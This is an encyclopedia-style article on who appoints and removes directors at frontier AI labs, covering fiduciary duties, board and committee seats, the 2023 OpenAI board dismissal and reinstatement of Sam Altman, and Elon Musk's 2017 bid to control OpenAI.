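# Board dissent and governance seats at frontier AI labs

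## Who appoints an AI lab's directors, and what a seat gives its holder

In November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he was back, and three of the four had agreed to give up their seats. In September 2026 the same nonprofit, by then called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, to its board.

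Both events concern a governance seat, which is a formal role in overseeing a company as a director, committee member, observer or trustee. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Directors, employees, founders, investors and outside critics have pressed one or another of these companies for a seat, or have tried to use a seat they already had against management. A seat's value depends a good deal on who can take it away, and the five companies have very different rules for that.

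### What a board does, and what one director can do

A company's board of directors has the legal power to run it, but in practice leaves most of that work to the executives it picks. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also approves decisions too large for executives to make alone, such as issuing shares or selling the business. To do this, it receives information that outsiders never see, such as accounts before publication, legal advice and, at an AI lab, perhaps the results of safety tests on an unreleased model. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, but they cannot order the board to take a particular action.

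A board's authority rests largely on its power to dismiss the chief executive, which it normally keeps even when a founder controls most of the votes. Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Reuters, in remarks that appear in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, that removal is usually the board's decision and that a controlling shareholder relies on being able to replace the board. The directors of such a company could therefore dismiss the founder, but the founder could then replace them. At SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, the board can't dismiss Elon Musk on its own. According to a Reuters report carried by the Deccan Chronicle, the company's filing allows only the holders of a special class of shares to remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and Musk controls that class.

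A single director can do rather little alone, but it is more than nothing. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies have their legal home, a director can:

- vote;
- inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and go to court if the company refuses;
- have a dissent entered in the minutes, which for some decisions (an unlawful dividend, say) lifts personal liability from the dissenter and leaves it on the rest;
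- resign, at any time.

A director also has the small power to make the others meet and argue before the board acts, because the board needs every director's written consent to act without a meeting.

Nearly everything else takes a majority, including dismissing an executive, creating a committee and, usually, hiring an outside law firm to investigate the management. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats, one of them vacant, and a rule that the chief executive breaks ties. The six directors could have split three against three, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would then have decided. The vacant seat was one of the four that belong to an independent trust.

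### The kinds of seat

A voting director has one vote on each matter that comes before the board. Boards delegate much of their work to committees, most of which (audit, pay, the nomination of new directors) review and recommend. A committee seat carries a different kind of power when the committee can stop something on its own authority. The main example among the labs is the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can hold back the release of a model.

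Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, listed its members in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. A committee's title is a poor guide to its power, because in an ordinary company the board that sets up a committee can also abolish it. A committee's power to stop things is secure only to the extent that something prevents the full board from taking it back.

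A board observer may attend meetings and read the board papers but may not vote. Observers are common in venture-backed companies, where an investor wants to monitor its investment without taking on a director's legal duties. Their rights come from a contract, which usually lets the company exclude them from parts of a meeting, such as when lawyers are giving advice. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, took an observer seat there after Sam Altman's firing and reinstatement as CEO in November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024.

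The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, under terms that insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has been one of them since 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, as loops notes. They also advise the board and the company's leadership. NDTV Profit concluded from the company's prospectus that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. To remove him, they would have to elect directors willing to do it, which is slower and leaves the final decision to directors who may disagree with the trustees once on the board.

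An adviser can only give advice, and the company can end the role at any time. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees petitioned against one of its members.

The newest of these roles is the embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a lab's systems and staff. Anthropic has committed to accepting such evaluators. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the company's filing as a promise to do this even if other labs don't, but to slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. An embedded evaluator might well learn more about an unreleased model than any director knows, but would have no vote on its release.

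### What directors owe, and who can sue them

A board seat carries a vote and a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company or, in a charity, for its purpose. The labs fall under three legal forms, which differ more in who can sue to enforce the duty than in how the duty is worded.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Judges usually do not second-guess a business decision that informed and disinterested directors made in good faith. Companies may also state in their charters that directors will not pay damages for mere carelessness, and nearly all do. Shareholders usually challenge directors through a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX* gives the standard modern example, the suit that a small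 Tesla shareholder brought in 2018 over Musk's $56 billion pay package.

Directors' legal duties also cover safety, but only narrowly. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the risks central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people, because on the facts alleged the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. It is unclear how far a court would apply this principle to an AI lab, but it seems to favour directors who ask for safety reports and keep minutes, whatever they then decide.

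This route is much narrower at SpaceX, which its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) identifies as a Texas company. Texas lets a listed company refuse derivative suits from anyone who owns less than a set share of its stock, up to 3%. TechCrunch estimated that a plaintiff would need roughly $52 billion of SpaceX stock, based on a valuation of $1.75 trillion. SpaceX's bylaws also send most disputes to a new Texas business court or to compulsory arbitration. The law professor Ann Lipton told TechCrunch that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit."

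A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the business that the OpenAI Foundation oversees, are both PBCs. The purpose in Anthropic's charter is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), which also describes the balancing duty. Anthropic has warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its short, medium or long-term financial interests, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

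This is closer to a permission to put safety first than a legal obligation to do so. Under the Delaware statute, directors who strike the balance satisfy their duty if they are informed and disinterested and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision. That standard gives directors good protection against shareholders angry about a vote to delay a model, and nearly as much against anyone else angry about a vote to release it.

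Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce PBC directors' duty to balance interests; other people affected by the company's conduct cannot. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, about 24,000 shares would have been enough, which a small fund and perhaps a determined employee could acquire. OpenAI Group has no listed shares, so the full 2% applies there.

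A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their loyalty to the charitable purpose, and the state attorney general enforces that duty for the public. The OpenAI Foundation answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. A director may in some circumstances sue fellow directors, but donors usually have no standing unless they attached enforceable conditions to their gifts. Attorneys general have wide powers, but they also have to run for election and oversee many other charities. Enforcement therefore depends largely on whether one or two public officials care about the charity's purpose, whereas in a public benefit corporation it depends on whether anyone with enough shares cares about the public purpose.

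### Who elects and removes the directors

Under the ordinary Delaware rule for a company with shares, whoever can outvote the other shareholders can elect directors and remove them, with or without a reason. The directors cannot remove one of their own. In a charity without voting members, however, the sitting directors choose new directors and can vote a colleague out. This is how four of OpenAI's six directors could remove Altman from the board as well as fire him as chief executive.

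The table is current as of the beginning of December 2026. The entries for Anthropic and SpaceX come from the documents they filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) and SpaceX's *S-1/A*. The entries for OpenAI come from the company's own account of its October 2025 restructuring. Those for Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta come from their annual proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote.

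| Company | Legal form | Who elects the directors | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Charity | The sitting directors | The sitting directors |
| OpenAI Group | PBC | The OpenAI Foundation | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | PBC | The LTBT elects four of seven; shareholders elect three, with 50.1% of the vote in the founders' hands | The LTBT for its four; shareholders, on the same count, for the rest |
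| Alphabet | Ordinary company | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half the votes | The same voters |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of the votes | The same voters |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Ordinary company (Texas) | Class B holders elect 51%; all shareholders elect the rest; Musk has a majority in both votes | Class B holders for their 51%; all shareholders for the rest, except that only Class B can remove Musk |

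Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all rely on supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares and let founders control a company while owning a minority of it. SpaceX goes furthest. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, pointed out in a letter to the company that Class B holders would keep the right to elect 51% of the board as long as a single Class B share existed (CII 2026). An outside investor who wants a board seat needs the founder's agreement at Meta or SpaceX, and both founders' agreement at Alphabet, even if every other shareholder supports the investor.

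*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares Anthropic's five classes of stock to the New York Times's share structure. The Times is the closer match in one respect, because a family trust holds the shares that elect most of its board. Anthropic's seven co-founders cast their 50.1% as a block through their own company, the Founder LLC, by majority vote among themselves. For now, that block decides three of the seven board seats. But thezvi reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust's four seats are less secure than the table suggests.

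OpenAI's two rows are also less separate than they appear. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince joined the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group at the same time in July 2026, and that Bret Taylor chairs both. The Foundation can dismiss any director of the business, so people who sit on both boards hold that power over themselves.

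Anthropic and SpaceX are also "controlled companies" under the rules of Nasdaq, which lists them both. The term means that one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations, and Fortune (2026) reported that institutional investors objected to SpaceX having this status. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles nominations and governance. That committee is a natural place to start for anyone who hopes to be a candidate for a seat outside the trust's control.

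### How a dispute escalates

Most people who object to what a lab is doing have no board seat. They first go to a manager, the safety team or the legal department, and the person who decides on the complaint is often the person it is about. Since January 2026, a California law on frontier AI has required the largest developers to keep an anonymous reporting channel for employees who work on catastrophic risks, send the complainant monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

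That last requirement leads to the next step, an appeal to the board or one of its committees. Directors have a right to be heard there, which employees lack, and can also ask for the records. This is much of the practical reason critics want a seat. An investor who gets no answer can submit a shareholder proposal, which is a resolution (usually advisory) for the annual meeting, or run a proxy contest, which means asking the other shareholders to elect its candidates instead of the board's. Neither is likely to succeed where founders hold most of the votes.

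After that, the dispute moves outside the company. An attorney general can investigate a charity, securities regulators can look into whether a company misled its investors, and anyone with standing can sue. These routes are all slow. Going to the press is quicker and needs nobody's permission, but an employee who does so may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a director almost certainly has a duty of confidentiality to the company. Both therefore tend to go to the press late, anonymously, or after they have left.

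Resignation is usually a director's last step because it immediately ends the right to vote and to see the company's books. The director can still explain the decision in a letter. If a director of a listed American company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and the company knows it, the company must report the disagreement to the securities regulator within four business days and attach any letter the director wrote about it. Anthropic became subject to this rule when it listed in November 2026. OpenAI is still private and does not have to explain a director's departure.

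## OpenAI, 2023: the board dismisses its chief executive and is replaced

By 2023 Microsoft and other investors had put billions of dollars into a subsidiary of OpenAI's nonprofit, but they had no vote on the nonprofit's board and could not remove its directors. The nonprofit's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits humanity. The directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023, and a settlement reached the following Tuesday night brought him back.

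### Six directors and three empty seats

OpenAI began the year with nine directors. By the summer three had left and nobody had replaced them: Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman running for president. *Artificial* (2024), a Wall Street Journal podcast series, counts three company insiders and three independents among the six who remained.

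| Director | Main role | On 17 November | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and his seat | Got the job back at once and the seat in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | Lost his seat, then resigned as president | Returned as president without a seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted to dismiss Altman | Gave up his seat; left OpenAI in May 2024 |
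| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted to dismiss Altman | Kept his seat |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to dismiss Altman | Gave up her seat |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Voted to dismiss Altman | Gave up her seat |

A majority required four votes, so neither group could act alone, and a new director in one of the empty seats might well give one group control of the board. The New York Times reported that the directors had vetted four candidates for one seat but could not agree on any.

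A few days after the dismissal, the writer Gwern offered an explanation, which Willison (2023) reposted. If Altman had got rid of Toner, the three insiders would have outnumbered the other two independents and could have filled every vacancy with allies. This explanation guesses at Altman's motive and assumes that Sutskever would have voted with him. But Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of sworn evidence he gave in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had not thought it feasible until the departures of 2023 left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

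### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. One passage described Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude as a costly and therefore credible sign of caution, and contrasted it with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, which had set off a rush among competitors to cut corners. According to the New York Times, Altman complained to Toner that the paper could hurt OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He also told colleagues that criticism from a director carries a lot of weight.

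Altman's objection to Toner's paper had some merit, and Sutskever agreed with him at the time. Sutskever testified that he remembered the paper mainly for praising Anthropic, and that publishing it while on OpenAI's board was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and at one stage supported it, but a few weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

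The dispute then moved from Toner's conduct to Altman's. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports Toner's claim that Altman lied to other directors to push her out. According to press accounts, he told one director that McCauley wanted Toner gone, which McCauley had never said. A person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker in December 2023 that he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board. By Toner's account, the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal, so the episode strengthened a case they were already building.

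### Sutskever's memos

The case against Altman rested largely on documents Sutskever compiled. After he talked to the three independent directors about Altman, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever replied with a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

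Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a self-deleting email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever also wrote a separate memo about Brockman. According to TheZvi's *OpenAI #16*, a long New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 put the material at about seventy pages of messages. The second memo may account for the difference.

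Much of the Altman memo concerned office politics, such as what Altman had promised to which executive. One section dealt with safety and alleged that Altman had misled Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought of sending the new GPT-4 Turbo model to the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI-Microsoft panel that reviewed releases.

Toner has said that two executives came to the board that October with their own accounts. She said they described "psychological abuse" and gave the directors supporting documents (Zeff, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*). In video testimony, she said that Sutskever's approach to the board was a starting point, but that no single incident decided the matter (Fortune, 2026). She said the directors had seen a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

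### The vote and the stated reason

The four directors acted quickly and told almost nobody in advance. On the Thursday night they told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. At noon on Friday Altman joined a video call and learned that he had been dismissed. Brockman, who was not on the call, learned a few minutes later that he had lost his board seat but could stay on as president. Microsoft found out just before the public did.

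The only reason the board gave in its announcement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. It gave no example. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal recounts in *Artificial* that the board then went quiet and never explained what he was supposed to have done.

### Five days

Brockman resigned that evening and three senior researchers followed him. Altman has claimed that he at first meant to accept the decision. The New Yorker reports that he flew home to San Francisco the same day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", where his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. McCauley testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), that directors were hearing about calls in which Altman and Brockman told employees there had been "an evil coup".

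The board also met OpenAI's executives, who warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed under oath that Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. By Toner's account, a company lawyer then told the directors that they would breach their fiduciary duty if OpenAI fell apart. Toner called this an "intimidation tactic" in a December interview that Fortune (2023) reported. The lawyer's warning would have had some force in an ordinary company, but it is possible, if uncomfortable, to argue that a charity's purpose can outlive the organisation.

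On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices, and attributed it to a breakdown in communication. That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies, with Anthropic's people in charge. Sutskever, who was on the call, was very unhappy about the idea and did not know which side had approached the other. He recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

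Altman came back to the office on Sunday to negotiate. Murati, who had supplied the evidence against him, was by then working for his return. CBS News describes a text exchange, later a trial exhibit, in which Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear said publicly that he had checked the reasons for Altman's removal before accepting the job, and that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement on safety.

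A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to join the new group unless the board reinstated both men, appointed two new independent directors and resigned in full. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, which summarizes a legal paper, gives the number of signers as 700 of 770 employees. OpenAI later put it at more than 730, or over 95%. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote the same day that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

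Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had a majority after Sutskever changed his mind. Altman and Brockman had already lost their seats on the six-member board, so the three held three of the four remaining votes. Nobody could appoint a new director without them, which gave them bargaining power. In the settlement of Tuesday night, Altman returned as chief executive and accepted an independent investigation, but neither he nor Brockman got a board seat back. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

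The outgoing board got more than its reputation for total defeat suggests, since the staff had demanded that every director resign. It got less on AI safety, the subject two of its members cared about most. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the new directors had worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

### Why a board with full legal power lost

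The directors could choose OpenAI's chief executive but could not make anyone work for that person. Most of the company's value lay in its employees, who could leave. California, where most of them lived, refuses to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements, so researchers could resign and start at a competitor the same week.

The directors had also prepared no explanation, and could not give staff, executives or their own second interim chief executive a reason that would justify such a sudden dismissal. This is the best-documented cause, because people on both sides describe it. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

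Some of the silence was deliberate. In March 2025 Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence came from Murati, who was then among those demanding an explanation. Toner explained the secrecy before the dismissal in an interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, saying that Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board if he had suspected anything. But consulting nobody in advance also leaves a board without people prepared to defend its decision.

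Money probably mattered, though how much is uncertain. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and press reports said the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Toner mentioned the sale as one reason people went along, together with affection for colleagues, fear of losing work they cared about, and fear of retaliation from Altman. The evidence on equity is circumstantial. It shows what the staff stood to lose, but nobody has shown how many would have signed without that incentive. Sutskever, who held a stake, testified that losing it had not concerned him that weekend, though his lawyer stopped him from saying how much it was worth.

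Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. The company had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, much of it as computing credit, supplied the machines OpenAI trained its models on, and held a licence to the technology. On Tuesday its chief technology officer promised that any OpenAI employee who joined Microsoft would keep the same pay. Without such an offer, 700 people would have had to find jobs one by one, and many would presumably have waited to see what Shear did. The staff letter is good evidence of this, since the signatories relied on Microsoft's assurance when they made their demand.

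The board also had few outside supporters. OpenAI's investors lobbied for Altman, no public official with authority over charities spoke up for the directors, and the one organisation known to have discussed a rescue with them was a competitor. Among well-known figures, Musk came closest to defending the directors, writing that Sutskever would not have taken such drastic action unless he felt it was absolutely necessary. Musk had fallen out with Altman years before and had just started his own AI company, so his comment is unlikely to have helped much.

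I would put Microsoft's offer and the missing explanation ahead of the rest.

Employees might have split over the dismissal if they had known what was in the memos. They might also have given the board a week or two to make its case if they had not had somewhere to go together.

### Microsoft's observer seat

Nadella said during the crisis that OpenAI's governance had to change and that he did not want more surprises. When the new board formally took over on 29 November 2023, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that Microsoft had chosen Dee Templeton, one of its vice-presidents. The seat gave Microsoft no say over who ran OpenAI, but made it more likely that Microsoft would learn of any future dismissal before the public announcement.

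Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024. It told OpenAI by letter that it no longer needed an observer, citing the new board's progress and its own confidence in the company's direction. At the time, Britain's competition regulator was examining whether the partnership amounted to a merger, and the US Federal Trade Commission was studying large companies' investments in AI developers. The European Commission had decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but was still asking about the terms of their deal.

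Neither company gave this scrutiny as the reason, but it is the more persuasive explanation. An observer seat was of little use to Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and it gave regulators a visible sign of influence. Apple, which press reports said had been about to get a similar seat, did not take one either. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors.

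### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation that Altman had accepted, working for a committee of Taylor and Summers. According to the summary OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, the lawyers held dozens of interviews with members of the old board, executives and other witnesses, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

The reviewers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They criticised the board for acting quickly, without warning the important parties, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. On the day it announced these findings, OpenAI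 returned Altman to the board and added three new directors.

The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" clears him only modestly, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when his conduct does not require it. The lawyers accepted that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had the right to act on it. The summary does not settle whether he had misled them, which is the question most readers wanted answered.

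OpenAI did not publish the underlying report or the evidence on any particular allegation. In a May 2024 article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had neither explained how the reviewers reached their conclusion nor shared the report inside or outside the company, according to the news site The Decoder. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, later said that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but was too far removed from the process to judge its integrity.

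### What witnesses said under oath

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026 and ended in a verdict for Altman's side (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The jury decided Musk's claims against OpenAI, not whether the board had been right in 2023. But most of the people involved testified under oath for the first time, and their testimony helps and hurts both sides.

Complaints about Altman from well inside the company helped the former directors. In recorded testimony, Murati said Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, and was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and a culture in which others had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty.

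Sutskever confirmed at trial that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", 97.9 WEVE reported. He added that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. This complicates the finding that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal. At least one director thought that a man he could not trust should not be in charge of building AGI, though the directors do not seem to have dismissed Altman over a particular model.

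Questioned in his deposition by OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, Sutskever said he had not checked some of the memo's claims with the people it named. He had written that Altman was pushed out of his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Lightcap, and had not checked it with Lightcap. (Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, disputes the New Yorker's version of that departure.) Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and did not know whether the safety panel had reviewed the model. The memo suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had. Asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said that it "didn't occur" to him. He still thought second-hand knowledge was useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation".

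This supports WilmerHale's criticism that the board made no full inquiry, but it doesn't show that the allegations were false, and Murati has since repeated the central one on oath. It also weakens the idea that the directors acted on impulse. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever had collected evidence for about a year, whereas in the deposition he said he had considered the removal for that long. Either way, he had plenty of time to check the allegations with a few phone calls.

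The witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever and Murati both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

### Two readings of the dismissal

For the directors, the dismissal was about whether a board can oversee a company when it depends on the chief executive for information. Toner has given examples since 2024. She says the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman did not tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI, and that he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said that the directors were not getting what they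 needed to do their job, and that the job was impossible without trust in the chief executive.

Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that ChatGPT had started as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. OpenAI has said that Altman's ownership of the fund was a temporary legal arrangement from which he drew no profit, and it later transferred the ownership. These are fair answers about the product and the money, but they are weaker on disclosure, because directors can hardly judge whether an arrangement is harmless if they don't know it exists.

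Altman told the court that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and had been very public and very painful, ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. His supporters see a small, inexperienced board that acted on hearsay, gave him no hearing and nearly destroyed the company it was supposed to look after. They point out that almost the entire staff wanted him back. Taylor and Summers wrote that they had found him highly forthcoming since his return. The EIN Presswire summary of legal scholarship goes further and argues that such boards can defeat their own mission.

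OpenAI's lawyers also asked whether Toner was loyal to a competitor. She had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a foundation once led by Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. No testimony so far shows that Toner acted on Anthropic's behalf, although this connection looks awkward alongside the paper and the merger call. Sutskever, who had been planning to remove Altman the longest, opposed the merger.

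The two sides disagree less about the cause than their language suggests. The board's announcement, WilmerHale and Toner all describe a loss of trust. The sides disagree about whether the directors had good enough grounds for losing trust in Altman, and whether they should have tried something short of dismissal first, such as hiring investigators or filling the empty board seats. The New Yorker's reporting gives one reason to think milder measures would have failed. On a call after the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception, and people on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he does not recall it.

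On 4 November 2026, Nilay Patel of The Verge asked Toner on his podcast whether she would vote to dismiss Altman again. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she said that of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful. She said her position on whether Altman can be trusted was clear, but she thought the world would be in a bad way if its hopes rested on any one person being trustworthy. She argued for structures that give more people a part in the decisions.

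## Elon Musk and OpenAI: from a demand for control to a trial

OpenAI's founders argued about relying on one person long before Toner did. In 2017 that person was Elon Musk, a co-founder, a director and the largest donor. According to Brockman's notes from that November, Musk said he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash. He asked for control of a planned for-profit company and did not get it. He left the board in 2018, sued OpenAI in 2024, tried to buy it in 2025 and lost at trial in 2026.

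### What Musk asked for in 2017

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that their research would need billions of dollars' worth of computing, more than they could expect from donors. Musk had doubted the nonprofit form from the start, telling Altman in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. When an OpenAI program beat leading players of the video game Dota 2 in August 2017, Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step.

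OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails and text messages from the talks that followed. It did so after Musk had sued, and it chose which ones to include. According to these messages, Shivon Zilis, then Musk's go-between with OpenAI, told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of the shares. Musk told the others that he would need to be chief executive.

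On the night of 12 September Musk described the board he wanted. As the main investor, he would appoint four directors, and the ordinary shareholders would elect three, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". New investors and independent directors would bring the board to 12 members, and perhaps 16. On a board of 16, his four seats would be a quarter of the total, which he called his minimum comfort level.

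Musk also proposed that nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block a newcomer. Musk's control would have shrunk quickly only if he allowed it, because his four appointees could have blocked new directors and kept their majority of the original seven. The other founders could have blocked his candidates too. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the plan, named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

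### The refusal

The others came close to accepting. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they would give up shares and personal control and make themselves "easily firable" to keep working with him. But they would not accept a structure that gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, and they replied that the negotiation had shown how much it mattered to him. They did not want to create a position from which anyone could become a dictator, whatever that person currently intended.

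Musk had argued that the other founders' ability to leave was their greatest protection. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed, arguing that a company close to building AGI would matter more than any individual in it. The staff's threat to leave succeeded in November 2023, which supports Musk's view, at least for a company that still needs its researchers.

In the same email, the two men told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him and that they had not been able to fully trust his judgments. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the episode as the power struggle that led to Altman getting the job.

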